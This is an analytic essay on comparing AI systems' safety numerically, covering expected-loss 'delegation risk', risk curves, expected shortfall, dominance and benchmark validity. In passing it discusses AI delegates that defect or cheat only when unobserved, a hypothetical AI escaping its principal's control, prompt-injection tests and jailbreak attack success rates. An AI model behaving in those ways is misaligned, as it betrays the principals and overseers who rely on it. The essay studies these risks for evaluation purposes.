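# Can One AI System Be Shown by Numbers to Be Safer Than Another?

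## What does it mean to call one AI system a riskier delegate than another?

A principal is someone who delegates a task, and a delegate is whoever or whatever carries it out on the principal's behalf. The delegate can be a person, an ordinary program or an AI system, such as a large language model with access to a company's code. Delegating spares the principal the work but carries the risk that the delegate will cause harm while doing it. To call one AI system a riskier delegate than another is to claim that a principal should expect more harm from the first.

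*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Chari and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples of delegation between people. Investors leave their money to an adviser whose fees they would rather not pay, and patients leave their health to a doctor who spends less time on their case than they would like. Both delegate because the adviser or doctor is better at the job than they are.

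*A Walk-Through* describes a smaller case that is easier to put numbers on. Alice gives Bob $1,000 in cash to take across town. There is a 2 percent chance that he loses the money, a 1 percent chance that he steals it, a 5 percent chance of a delay that costs Alice $200, and a 0.5 percent chance that he delivers only part of the money, which costs her $500. Multiplying each chance by its cost gives $20, $10, $10 and $2.50, for a total of $42.50 per delivery. If the percentages are right, this is Alice's average loss over a great many deliveries, though she loses nothing on most of them and $1,000 on a bad one.

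Each specific way in which a delegate can cause harm is a harm mode, and the general formula is the one Alice has just used:

**Delegation risk = Σ P(harm mode) × damage(harm mode)**

The harm modes need not be independent, because expected losses can be added even when the events behind them tend to occur together. But the list must not count the same loss twice, and any harm mode that nobody thought of adds zero to the sum.

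Expected loss is an old idea, but the name "delegation risk", and the plan to manage AI systems with it, come from a framework that Ozzie Gooen of the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, a small non-profit, documented online in 2025. In the framework's *Introduction*, Gooen claims that the formula lets a principal determine numerically whether one AI system is safer than another, "at least in principle, and sometimes in practice", though the answer is "only as good as your estimates". *About This Site* says that Gooen wrote the documentation in a few days with substantial help from Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and that its formulas and numbers are "illustrative, not validated". Its dollar figures are therefore not findings, but they do show what using the formula requires and where it is easy to go wrong.

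### The research assistant

The main example in Gooen's *Delegation Risk* is a research assistant with three components: a summariser that digests papers, a code deployer that puts software into use, and a coordinator that directs the other two.

| Component | Harm mode | Probability | Damage | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summariser | Misrepresents findings | 0.02 | $5,000 | $100 |
| Summariser | Leaks proprietary data | 0.001 | $50,000 | $50 |
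| Code deployer | Deploys buggy code | 0.05 | $20,000 | $1,000 |
| Code deployer | Deploys malicious code | 0.0001 | $1,000,000 | $100 |
| Coordinator | Misroutes a task | 0.01 | $2,000 | $20 |
| Coordinator | Grants excessive permissions | 0.005 | $100,000 | $500 |

The components come to $150, $1,100 and $520, for a total of $1,770, which is within the assistant's risk budget of $2,000 a month. Since the code deployer takes up more than half of that budget, Gooen adds a verifier, a program that stops 99 percent of malicious deployments. This reduces the contribution of malicious code from $100 to $1, and he gives the new total as $671.

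That total is wrong because it adds only $150, $1 and $520. It omits the $1,000 for buggy code, which the verifier in the example does nothing to reduce. The correct total is $1,671, so the verifier has saved the principal $99, or about 6 percent of the original risk, rather than the 62 percent calculated from the published total. A principal who trusted the $671 figure would buy the verifier and feel safe, although halving the rate of buggy releases would have saved $500, five times as much.

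The error also affects Gooen's comparison with a nuclear plant. He converts the monthly figure to about $8,000 a year and finds it roughly comparable to the plant's expected loss of $10,000 a year, which is a one-in-a-million yearly chance of core damage times $10 billion. The corrected figure is about $20,000 a year, twice the plant's. The plant's figure is no more reliable, since the framework's own *Glossary* lists a typical target for core damage of 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year. At those rates, the plant's expected loss would be between $100,000 and $1 million a year, and the research assistant would look very safe by comparison.

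### Per task or per month?

The table lists a probability of 0.05 for buggy code without a unit, so it could mean 5 percent of deployments or 5 percent of months. This is a more serious problem than the missing $1,000. The budget is monthly, so the sum makes sense only if the probabilities are monthly too. If instead the assistant deployed code 100 times a month and each deployment had a 5 percent chance of a costly bug, buggy code alone would cost $100,000 a month on average, fifty times the budget.

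Elsewhere in the framework, the unit changes from page to page. Alice's risk was per delivery, but the *Glossary* measures delegation risk in dollars per time period. *Risk Calculator*, which replaces the single probabilities with distributions, uses the chance that a harm mode occurs each month. *Delegation Risk Calculator* gives a customer-support bot a 0.05 probability of a wrong answer, again without a unit, and adds up its four harm modes to "$195/month". If that probability is monthly, the bot gives about one wrong answer every twenty months, which is implausibly few. One wrong answer in twenty conversations is believable, but if all four probabilities are per conversation, then $195 is the expected cost of a single conversation, and the expected cost of a thousand is $195,000.

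The examples lack a task volume, which is the number of tasks, hours or miles over which one counts the harms. Any rate needs a task volume as its denominator, and if two delegates' rates have different denominators, someone must convert the rates before comparing the delegates.

### Delegates A and B

Two hypothetical AI systems, A and B, deploy code for the same principal. In this example, a faulty release costs the principal $5,000 and a data breach costs $5 million.

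| | A: probability per task | A: cost per task | B: probability per task | B: cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty release ($5,000) | 0.002 | $10 | 0.001 | $5 |
| Data breach ($5 million) | 0.000001 | $5 | 0.000002 | $10 |
| **Delegation risk** | | **$15** | | **$15** |

By the formula, neither A nor B is the riskier delegate. At 1,000 tasks a month, each costs the principal $15,000 a month in expected harm. A would produce about two faulty releases a month and a breach about once every 83 years, while B would produce one faulty release a month and a breach about once every 42 years.

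If B works faster and the principal gives it 3,000 tasks a month while A still gets 1,000, B's expected harm rises to $45,000 a month and A's stays at $15,000. The two are still equally risky per task, but the principal now expects three times as much harm from B as from A. Which comparison matters depends on whether another delegate, with risks of its own, would have done the extra 2,000 tasks anyway.

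*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) follows one company that set out to double its developers' output with AI. The study estimates that pull requests (proposed changes to the code) per developer rose by 80 percent and that reverts, which undo an earlier change, rose by 40 percent per developer. Each developer therefore produced more reverts even though the rate per pull request did not rise. Reverts are a crude measure of harm, since some faults go unnoticed and some reverts are harmless tidying, but with a better measure, total harm would still depend on both the harm per pull request and the number of pull requests.

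When converting risk per task to risk per month, the formula should use the expected number of occurrences for any harm that can recur within the month. At 1,000 tasks a month, A produces two faulty releases on average, which at $5,000 each gives an expected loss of $10,000. The chance of at least one faulty release is about 86 percent, and multiplying $5,000 by 0.86 gives only $4,300, because that probability counts a month with several faulty releases the same as a month with one. For very rare harms, such as the breach, the expected number and the probability are nearly identical, so either can be used.

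### More than a model

Alice can lower her delegation risk without finding a better courier than Bob or making him more honest or careful. If she puts the cash in a locked bag that only the recipient can open, the chance of theft falls to 0.1 percent and the chance of partial delivery falls to zero. This reduces her delegation risk from $42.50 to $31. Adding a tracker to the bag reduces it to $15.50 (Gooen's total of $16.50 is $1 too high).

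The $42.50 therefore depends on more than Bob, and an AI system's risk likewise depends on more than the system. It depends partly on permissions. In *Core Concepts*, an employee who may write cheques has a delegation risk of $110: $10 for clerical errors, $50 for unauthorised payments and $50 for fraud. Without the cheque book, all three risks disappear, whatever the employee's character. The risk also depends on the principal. A buggy release that costs an online shop $20,000 in lost sales may take up only an evening of a hobbyist's time.

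A delegate also includes its safeguards, and AI companies now sell one model with different sets of them. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have the same underlying model, but Fable 5 automatically passes certain requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. The chance that Fable 5 helps someone break into a network therefore depends on how reliably the rerouting catches such requests, and on what Opus 4.8 does with them. Testing only the underlying model would give both products the same figure, which would probably be wrong for Fable 5. A principal has to compare configurations of a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the successors to these products, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, describes them as "two configurations" of a single model.

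How risky a delegate is also depends on the task. *Barings, Boeing, and Bots* contrasts a pilot who leaves a well-defined phase of the flight to the autopilot, which is routine, with a pilot who leaves the landing to an untrained flight attendant, which would be appalling. But the attendant would be the better delegate for calming a frightened passenger. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, lists task traits that should shape the choice of delegate, including criticality (how bad a failure would be) and reversibility (how far anyone can undo the outcome). A model with a single error rate can therefore carry quite different risks when drafting an email, which is reversible, and when sending it, which is not.

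Herrmann and colleagues prove that a principal should be willing to leave every possible decision to a delegate, rather than use her own judgment, only if the delegate's values match hers almost perfectly. For a limited class of decisions, she can do well with a delegate whose values are some way off, provided it is accurate enough. The proof assumes that both parties are ideally rational, and Herrmann and colleagues grant that this is rarely true of people or neural networks. Although the result compares a delegate with the principal's own judgment, the lesson seems to carry over to comparisons between delegates. If no task is named, calling one system riskier than another would mean that it is riskier on every task, and few pairs of real systems are likely to differ so consistently.

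Even a complete comparison of this kind covers only the possible harms of delegating, not the benefits. A system that refuses every request has a delegation risk of about zero but is useless. Tomašev and colleagues observe that a delegator "rarely seeks to optimize a single metric" and has to trade risk against price, speed, quality and privacy. Delegation risk can be one factor in that trade-off, but a principal can't use it alone to decide whether to delegate at all.

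### Accident and defection

Bob might lose Alice's money or steal it, and she would want to know which was more likely even if the expected cost were the same. Gooen makes this distinction throughout his framework. In *Risk Formalization*, he writes delegation risk as the sum of accident risk and defection risk. Accident risk covers harm from errors, such as bugs, invented citations and cases the system cannot handle. Defection risk covers harm from a delegate that in effect pursues aims its principal does not share, whether or not it deceives anyone. The standard example of defection by a human delegate is the collapse of Barings Bank in 1995, after the trader Nick Leeson had concealed enormous losses.

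The distinction matters because the remedies differ. More testing and a more capable model should reduce accidents, but they do little about a delegate with the wrong aims, and greater capability may make such a delegate more dangerous.

In *Risk Decomposition*, Gooen splits the research assistant's $1,770 of risk into $1,276 from accidents and $494, or 28 percent, from defection. The split depends heavily on two guesses. The possibility that the coordinator grants excessive permissions on purpose accounts for $400 of the $494, and Gooen gives it a probability of 0.004, against 0.001 for granting them by mistake. If the two probabilities were swapped, defection would fall to 11 percent of the total, which would stay at $1,770. A log of excessive permissions would not settle which guess was right, because the entry looks the same whether the coordinator meant to grant them or not. Tomašev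 and colleagues likewise say that opaque execution makes it hard to tell incompetence from malice when AI agents delegate to each other.

Gooen expects the balance to shift toward defection as systems improve, because smarter systems make fewer errors and get better at pursuing wrong goals. Some evidence points the other way. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked AI models each question at least 30 times and split the error into bias and variance (error = bias² + variance). Bias is the error in a model's average answer, and variance is the scatter of its answers around that average. Variance's share of the error is 0 when a model fails the same way every time and 1 when its failures are wholly inconsistent. That share grew as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions, on science questions, programming tasks and safety questionnaires. Model size had a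 mixed effect. Within one family of models, the larger ones failed more consistently on easy questions and somewhat less consistently on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. Hägele, Gema and colleagues expect future failures to resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

This is limited evidence against Gooen's forecast. The frontier models in the study date from 2025 and have since been surpassed. Consistency is also an imperfect sign of defection. A model that misreads the same unit of measurement every time shows pure bias without having any aim of its own, and a delegate that cheats only when it infers that nobody is watching could appear erratic.

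### Systems, versions and people

People who ask whether one AI system is safer than another may mean any of three comparisons, which differ in how much a principal can hold constant.

A principal choosing between two systems on the market, such as A and B, can have both work on the same code, with the same permissions and reviewers, so that any remaining difference comes from the systems. Built-in safeguards can differ, because they come with the product, and a principal who intends to use the product should leave them on during the comparison.

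Comparing a new version of a system with the old one is simpler in some ways, because the supplier, the job and the principal are the same. The principal also has a record of how the old version behaved, and Gooen's framework includes a rule for raising or lowering trust as such a record grows. But that record doesn't cover the new version, and principals tend to use a better version differently. Suppose an update halves A's rate of faulty releases but doesn't change its breach rate, so delegation risk falls from $15 to $10 per task. If the principal then doubles the workload from 1,000 to 2,000 tasks a month, expected monthly harm rises from $15,000 to $20,000.

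A comparison between an AI system and a person is the hardest to make fair. The same formula applies to both, but almost everything else differs, including the tasks and the cost of supervision. Herrmann and colleagues use the word "reach" for the range of problems that a delegate can get into. They argue that an AI system with abilities its principal lacks will meet different problems from the ones she would have met, some of them worse. Its mistakes and hers therefore come from different sets of tasks. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that in high-stakes work, the cost of monitoring an AI system closely enough may make a human the cheaper delegate.

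The safeguards also differ, sometimes without anyone having planned it. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) looks at how often software projects merge changes that nobody has reviewed. Most projects hardly ever do. Among those that do, the share of AI-written changes that skip review is 69 percent for tests, 41 percent for refactoring (restructuring code without altering what it does) and 25 percent for bug fixes. For human-written changes, it is between 8 and 14 percent for every type. The projects seem to skip review for AI work that they consider harmless, which may well be sensible. But a principal who counted the faults that reached users in those projects, and attributed them to the AI or human who wrote the code, would mostly be comparing reviewed human work with AI work that, for tests at least, was usually unreviewed.

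## When can a single number rank two systems?

Delegates A and B tie at $15 of expected harm per task. Even if the principal knows every probability and cost behind that figure exactly, she may have good reason to prefer one of them, because other sensible ways of reducing the same facts to one number give different results.

### Risk as a curve

People who assess nuclear power plants ran into this problem decades ago. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, defined risk as the answer to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? Each scenario gets a description sᵢ, a probability pᵢ and a measure of damage xᵢ, and the risk is the whole set of these triplets:

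**R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}**

To draw a risk curve, an analyst sorts the scenarios by damage and adds up their probabilities, starting from the worst. The running total at each level of damage is the chance of losing at least that much, and the curve plots these chances. If a task can end in a faulty release or a data breach but not both, the curves for A and B each have only two steps.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
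| Chance of losing $5,000 or more | 2,001 in a million | 1,002 in a million |
| Chance of losing $5 million or more | 1 in a million | 2 in a million |

The two curves cross. B is less likely to cause some harm, and A is less likely to cause a disaster. Kaplan and Garrick draw a pair of crossing curves for two plant designs and conclude that nobody can readily call either risk the bigger one. They reject the definition of risk as probability times consequence because it equates a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance whenever the products match. In their words, "a single number is not a big enough concept". (Even one curve is enough only when the probabilities are certain. Otherwise they ask for a family of curves.)

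There is still a good argument for expected loss. Over enough tasks, a principal's average loss settles close to the expected loss, so an insurer that covered thousands of firms using A or B could treat the two as equal. A single firm that gives its delegate 1,000 tasks a month will not reach that many tasks. Over ten years, it has about an 11 percent chance of a breach with A and 21 percent with B. If a breach would close the firm, those percentages matter much more to it than the $15.

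### Three measures, three rankings

| Measure | A | B | Riskier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss per task | $15 | $15 | Neither |
| Harmful incidents per million tasks | 2,001 | 1,002 | A |
| Expected shortfall, worst 1 in 10,000 tasks | $54,950 | $104,900 | B |

Counting incidents makes A about twice as bad, because nearly all incidents are faulty releases and a breach counts the same as a faulty release. Many safety tests report a similar count, the share of a model's answers that are unsafe. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) evaluates a way of training models to limit the harm in what they write rather than simply refuse or comply. It also grades how severe the unsafe answers are. The training moved answers from the more severe grades to the less severe ones, an improvement that a plain count would not have shown.

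Expected shortfall is the average loss within a chosen worst fraction of cases. If that fraction is 1 in 10,000, it covers the worst 100 of a million tasks. For A, these are on average one breach and 99 faulty releases, which cost $5,495,000 in total, or $54,950 per task. For B, they are on average two breaches and 98 faulty releases, which cost $104,900 per task.

The gap depends on the fraction, and the principal has to choose it.

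| Worst fraction of tasks | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | $15 | $15 |
| 1 in 100 | $1,500 | $1,500 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $9,995 | $14,990 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $54,950 | $104,900 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $5,000,000 | $5,000,000 |

The worst 1 in 100 tasks include every harmful task of either delegate, so the totals match again. The worst 1 in a million are all breaches. Expected shortfall distinguishes A from B only at cutoffs between these two.

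A principal also can't multiply a shortfall per task to get one per month, as she can with expected loss. At 1,000 independent tasks a month, multiplying A's shortfall of $54,950 per task gives about $55 million, far more than A is ever likely to cost in a month. She has to work out the distribution of monthly losses and average its tail. The worst 1 percent of months cost roughly $530,000 on average with A and $1.02 million with B.

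Real models show the same pattern. *SHARP* (2026), a method for measuring social harms in language models' answers, reports each model's average risk and its expected shortfall over the worst 5 percent of prompts. Several models have similar averages but differ substantially in expected shortfall. *SHARP* suggests that a principal use expected shortfall to exclude models above a set limit, not to rank them, and then choose among the rest on other grounds. That seems sensible when small differences in rank mean little, though the principal then has to defend the limit.

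### When every measure agrees

Sometimes the choice of measure makes no difference. Suppose that, for every amount, one delegate is no more likely than another to lose at least that much, and for some amounts it is less likely. The first delegate then has first-order stochastic dominance over the second, and its risk curve never rises above the other's. Anyone who prefers losing less to losing more must rank the first delegate above the second or call them equal, however they feel about disasters. If B had A's breach rate of 1 in a million and kept its own rate of faulty releases, it would dominate A.

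With B's actual breach rate, the curves cross, so neither system first-order dominates the other. This is why the count and the expected shortfall could rank the systems differently.

A does, however, meet a weaker condition. Second-order stochastic dominance requires agreement only among principals who dislike risk, meaning that they would never accept a gamble in place of its average cost. *Law-Invariant Return and Star-Shaped Risk Measures* (2023) states that this condition is equivalent to comparing expected shortfall at every possible fraction. A's expected shortfall is never above B's, either at the fractions in the table or at those between them, so A is the less risky delegate in this sense. One can think of B's losses as A's losses spread further apart around the same average. A principal who dislikes risk has no reason to choose B on grounds of harm, and most such principals would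 choose A.

A small change in B's breach rate would overturn this verdict. If the rate were 1.9 in a million instead of 2, B's expected loss would fall to $14.50 per task, below A's $15, but its shortfall over the worst 1 in 10,000 tasks would still be $99,905, far above A's. Neither delegate would then dominate, and risk-averse principals could disagree about which to use.

*Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (2023) recommends second-order tests for choosing between language models, on the ground that first-order comparisons do not assess the worst outputs properly. Developers can also build dominance into training. Safe RLHF, a method for training a model to be both helpful and harmless, limits the average harmfulness of its answers, whereas *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) limits the whole distribution of harmfulness. Models trained this way gave a higher proportion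 of safe answers than a model trained on the average alone. But the experimenters trained several such models, each weighting parts of the distribution differently, and a user would still have to choose among them.

### What a reasonable measure must do

Gooen's *Delegation Risk* page refers readers who want firmer foundations to the literature on coherent risk measures, which Philippe Artzner and others introduced in finance in 1999. A measure is coherent if it satisfies four axioms, each of which rules out some measure that people have been tempted to use.

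The axiom of monotonicity requires that if one delegate never loses more than another, whatever happens, its risk is no higher. The measure "average loss plus one standard deviation" violates this axiom. A delegate that loses $1,000 on nine tasks out of ten and nothing on the tenth scores $1,200 ($900 plus a standard deviation of $300), while a delegate that loses $1,000 on every task scores only $1,000, because its losses don't vary.

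Translation invariance requires that adding a fixed cost of $10 to every task raise the measured risk by exactly $10. The measure is then in dollars, and a principal can read it as the reserve she needs to hold. The condition excludes incident counts, which are not measured in dollars, and the standard deviation, which a fixed cost does not change.

Positive homogeneity means that doubling every loss doubles the risk. It rules out measures that penalise large losses more than proportionally, and it is the easiest of the four axioms to doubt. A firm with $8 million in the bank survives a $5 million breach but not a $10 million one, so the second breach is more than twice as bad for that firm.

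The last axiom, subadditivity, says that the risk of two delegations together must not exceed the sum of their separate risks. The best-known measure that violates it is value at risk, the loss that a delegate exceeds in no more than a chosen fraction of cases. Suppose the principal sets that fraction at 3 months in 1,000. B causes a breach in about 2 months in 1,000, so the measure excludes breaches, and B's value at risk is $25,000, the cost of five faulty releases. If she runs two copies of B, each with 1,000 tasks a month, a breach occurs in about 4 months in 1,000, and their combined value at risk rises to more than $5 million. If she assessed the copies separately and added the results, she could report $50,000, a figure that leaves out breaches.

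The axiom applies only when combining the systems leaves their losses unchanged. If the two copies share passwords, an attacker who breaks into one can get into both. Running them together then creates new losses, and no axiom guarantees that the total will stay below the old sum. Critics of subadditivity make a similar point about banks that merge, since losses can then spread from one to the other. Even so, in 2016 the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, replaced value at risk with expected shortfall in its rules for market risk.

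Expected loss and expected shortfall are both coherent. *Star-shaped Risk Measures* (2021) gives a further reason to treat expected shortfall as the natural repair for value at risk. It is the smallest measure that is never below value at risk and always respects second-order dominance. *A theory for combinations of risk measures* (2018) cites a more general result that every coherent measure that depends only on the probabilities of the losses respects second-order dominance, as does the larger class of "convex" measures, which drop positive homogeneity. With the original numbers, then, a principal who accepts the axioms may call A and B equally risky or call B riskier, but she can't consistently call A riskier.

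### The mix of tasks

The $15 is an average over the tasks the principal assigns. Suppose half are routine changes and half are changes to code that handles customer data, and breaches can happen only in the second kind. A's overall breach rate of 1 in a million then means a rate of 2 in a million on customer-data tasks, and B's rate on those tasks is 4 in a million. If faulty releases are equally common in both kinds of task, the expected harm from a routine task is $10 with A and $5 with B, while the expected harm from a customer-data task is $20 with A and $25 with B.

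| Share of customer-data tasks | A: expected loss per task | B: expected loss per task | Lower risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $12 | $9 | B |
| 50% | $15 | $15 | Tie |
| 80% | $18 | $21 | A |

Both delegates are the same in every row. Two companies could publish opposite rankings of A and B from perfect records, and each would be right about its own work. A third company would be wrong to adopt either ranking without checking its own mix of work.

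Although the two delegates tied in the original comparison, the principal can do better than choosing one for everything. If she gives routine tasks to B and customer-data tasks to A, the expected loss falls to $12.50 per task, lower than either delegate achieves alone on the same mix. To find that option, she needs the figures for each kind of task, which the average doesn't show.

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) applies this reasoning to tests of whether chatbots refuse harmful requests. Refusal rates looked broadly similar across self-harm, hate speech, sexual content and violent extremism. When the study weighted the failure rates by estimates of how common each type of harm is in real use, the risks changed dramatically, because a 1 percent failure rate causes far more harm on a common request than on a rare one. The adjusted figures depend on which users the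 estimates are based on. A homework helper and a companionship app presumably receive very different requests, so the same model could need different weights for each.

### Harms with no common unit

So far, every harm has had a price. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, a page from an online engineering textbook, notes that engineers routinely convert harms to money, including material damage, ecological damage, injuries and deaths. But a principal may find it hard to put a dollar value on a leaked medical record, an injury, or a period in which an AI system acts and nobody can stop it.

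Kaplan and Garrick let damage have several dimensions, which turns the risk curve into a surface. They reproduce a table for a train shipment of spent nuclear fuel that gives the chance that at least a certain number of people receive at least a certain dose of radiation. The chance that a hundred or more people receive one particular dose is about 8.7 in a million, and the chance that ten or more receive ten times that dose is 8.9 in a million. Readers can decide which is worse. But using several dimensions makes systems harder to rank, because one system beats another outright only if it is at least as good on every dimension.

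Few real pairs are likely to be this easy to rank. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) compared twelve models on four sets of safety tests. The tests covered three categories of risk, including attacks that hide instructions in the material an AI agent reads, and misaligned behaviour by the agent itself. Some models' ranks changed sharply from one set of tests to another, and the study found no evidence that the four rankings agreed. With only twelve models, the study could have missed moderate agreement, and differences in test design may explain some of the changes in rank. Still, anyone who wanted to name an overall winner would have to decide how much each category of risk matters.

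Explicit weights let readers see how a score weighs minor violations against severe ones. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) scores an agent's safety risk as the probability that it violates a constraint, times the expected severity of the violation. Low severity counts as 0.25, medium as 0.5 and high as 1.0. If an agent commits several violations in one task, only the most severe one counts, so many minor violations can't outweigh a severe one.

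Across tasks, though, small errors can still outweigh grave ones. Suppose a principal rates A's and B's faulty releases as low severity and their breaches as high. A then scores 0.000501 and B 0.000252, so A appears about twice as risky. This happens because a breach counts only four times as much as a faulty release on this scale, whereas in dollars it counts a thousand times as much. A three-step scale may work well for distinguishing a damaged record from a deleted database, but it cannot represent harms that differ in size by a factor of a thousand.

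Because the weights are stated, a reader can find this problem and work out how to fix it. A and B tie if a breach is as bad as 1,000 faulty releases. A is safer if a breach is worse than that, and B is safer if it is less bad. The principal therefore only has to decide which side of 1,000 a breach falls on, and she can ask her colleagues or customers. Leaving the weights unstated would not avoid the question, since choosing B as the safer system already assumes that a breach is less bad than 1,000 faulty releases.

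The first objection to weights is that people refuse to trade some harms against others. Any finite weight on a death implies that enough faulty releases would be worse than the death, which many people deny. The second is that a very large weight can decide the ranking by itself. Suppose a delegate has a known chance of 1 in a billion per task of escaping its principal's control. If the principal prices that outcome at $10 billion, it adds $10 to the expected loss from each task. If she prices it at $1 trillion, it adds $1,000, and nothing else about the delegate affects the ranking. That price is contestable, but the result still looks like the sum of many measured harms.

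The ranking also depends on whose losses set the weights. Delegation risk counts only the costs that the principal bears, but a breach leaks her customers' data. If each breach costs them a further $5 million that she never has to pay, then including their losses raises A's expected harm to $20 per task and B's to $25, so the two systems tie only when the principal's losses alone are counted.

*AI Harmonics* (2025) focuses on the people affected. It sorts recorded AI incidents by type of harm and by the group harmed, ranks the groups by how severe the harm to them is, and measures how the incidents are concentrated among the groups. It uses only the order of severity, so nobody has to claim that harm to one group is, say, 3.7 times as bad as harm to another. But an order alone can't show whether many lesser harms are worse than a few greater ones, and A and B differ in just this way. Everyone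 agrees that a breach is worse than a faulty release, but the choice between A and B depends on how much worse it is.

Weights therefore seem most useful for harms that people already pay to avoid, insure against or compensate. For deaths and loss of control, a separate limit on each is easier to defend, with weights applied only to the delegates that stay within both limits. A limit can be arbitrary too, since it treats a delegate just inside it quite differently from one just outside, but it prevents fewer faulty releases from offsetting a greater chance of catastrophe.

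### Safer, or better to delegate to?

A principal wants the work done well and with little harm. Herrmann and colleagues consider both goals in their model of choosing a delegate. They describe a delegate by its accuracy (how close its beliefs are to the truth), its value alignment (how closely its aims match the principal's) and its reach.

When should a principal trust a delegate with every problem she might face? If it shares her values exactly, the condition is "total trust", a result that Herrmann and colleagues take from earlier work by Kevin Dorst and others. Whenever she learns that the delegate expects some quantity X to be at least t, she must expect the same:

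**E_principal[X | E_delegate(X) ≥ t] ≥ t, for every X and every t**

For example, if an adviser expects a project to earn at least $1 million, the principal must also expect it to earn at least $1 million after learning this. The same must hold for every other quantity and every threshold.

If the delegate's values may differ from hers, the condition is stricter. If she would prefer one option to another after learning exactly what the delegate believes and wants, the delegate must prefer it too. A single disagreement breaks the condition, because she might have handed over the choice between those two options.

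Dropping the word "every" makes delegation much easier to justify. In one of Herrmann and colleagues' examples, the principal will face a bet on rain and has no idea whether it will rain. Her delegate forecasts either 60 or 40 percent, and she believes that it always rains after the first forecast and never after the second. The delegate is badly underconfident, so it would turn down some bets that she would accept if she knew its forecast. Yet whatever the price of the bet, she does at least as well by letting the delegate decide as by deciding without the forecast.

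Misaligned values can be tolerable for the same reason. In another of their examples, a box holds −$400, $25, $100 or $225 with equal probability, and Alice must choose whether to open it. Opening it loses $12.50 on average, so she would leave it shut if she decided alone. Bob can rule out one of the wrong amounts before he decides, but unlike Alice, he judges each amount by its square root. He counts −$400 as −20 and $225 as 15, which gives large sums too little weight. The table compares Bob with a delegate that never opens the box and with one that has Bob's information and Alice's values.

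| Delegate | Average loss per box | Average gain per box | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never opens the box | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Bob | $33.33 | $56.25 | $22.92 |
| Bob's information, Alice's values | $0 | $29.17 | $29.17 |

Bob's values cost Alice $6.25 per box compared with the ideal delegate, but he still earns her $22.92 more than she would make alone. Herrmann and colleagues add a $50 fee for Bob and conclude that she should hire him anyway. This is a mistake, because the example assumes she cares about expected money, and any fee above $22.92 leaves her worse off than keeping the box shut. Their general point still holds with a smaller fee.

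Reach can have the same effect without any difference in information. In another example, Alice and Bob have identical beliefs and values, but she has access to three boxes and he has access to those three and two better ones. If each faces one of their available boxes at random, Alice makes $0.67 on average and Bob makes $1.90, so she gains by hiring him for any fee below $1.23. Herrmann and colleagues point out that even a delegate who tried to minimise her payoff could be worth using if its worst option were better than her best. Reach can also make a delegate not worth using, when it includes options far worse than any she could have chosen herself.

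Fudenberg and Liang (2026), in *Friend or Foe*, reach a related conclusion about an AI system whose alignment is unknown. A designer must decide which patients to treat, knowing only how often treatment succeeds in each group of patients. The AI could pick out the patients who would benefit or, if misaligned, those who would be harmed. The designer weighs the best case against the worst. Although the designer is equally unsure of the AI's alignment in every group, the best policy is usually to rely on it for some groups and not for others. A cautious designer uses it only in groups where treatment succeeds about half the time, because there the success rate gives little guidance. A designer who accepts more downside risk also uses it in groups with more predictable outcomes.

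The safer system is therefore not always the better one to delegate to, even when every number is known. Bob has the highest delegation risk of the three delegates in the table, and the delegate that never opens the box ties for the lowest. But Bob ranks second on what Alice can expect to gain overall, and the delegate that never opens the box ranks last. Kaplan and Garrick draw the same distinction for power plants. They say a larger risk can be acceptable if it brings enough benefit, and a small one is unacceptable if the same benefit is available with less risk.

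## When do two systems' safety test scores measure the same thing?

So far, the principal has known every probability behind the $15 for A and for B. Nobody knows such probabilities for real systems, so a principal has to infer them from test scores, usually from somebody else's tests. Two scores in the same table can measure different things.

One of the most common safety scores is the attack success rate. Testers list harmful goals, such as getting a chatbot to help with fraud, and try to make a system fulfil each one. A judge, either a person or another program, decides whether they succeeded. The attack success rate is the share of goals the system fulfilled. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that comparisons of these rates often don't support the conclusions that researchers draw from them.

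### Estimates and estimands

Chouldechova and colleagues use a medical trial to explain the problem. After three years, 65 percent of the patients on a new treatment are alive, compared with 40 percent of those on the standard one. These percentages describe the people in the trial, but a doctor cares about future patients. She can't observe the three-year survival rates that the whole patient population would have under each treatment, so she uses the percentages to estimate them. The true value that an estimate is meant to approximate is called an estimand.

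Safety scores are estimates, and a claim that one system is safer than another is about the quantities they estimate, called estimands. Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions that must both hold for the comparison to be meaningful. Conceptual coherence means that the estimands are comparable and bear on the claim. If a medical trial reported two-year survival for a new treatment and three-year survival for the standard one, the comparison would not show which treatment was better, however many patients took part. Measurement validity means that each score accurately measures its estimand. A trial that lost track of the sickest patients on one treatment would not meet this condition. A larger test would reduce sampling error, which comes from the chance selection of test cases, but it would not fix a failure of either condition.

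To state what an attack success rate is meant to estimate (its estimand), testers have to specify what counts as success, how often each kind of harmful goal comes up, and the conditions the attacker works under, including how many attempts are allowed. Many studies leave some of this out. Even a precise definition may not capture safety. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that one could define an unsafe answer as any answer containing the word "hibiscus" and measure that perfectly.

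A principal also needs to know how often each system is attacked, because delegation risk uses the probability of harm per task, while an attack success rate is the probability of harm given an attack. If one task in 10,000 involves an attack and 20 percent of attacks succeed, the probability of harm from an attack is 0.00002 per task. A system with twice the attack success rate could be the safer choice if it faced a tenth as many attacks because it ran inside a company's network.

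### One try or 392

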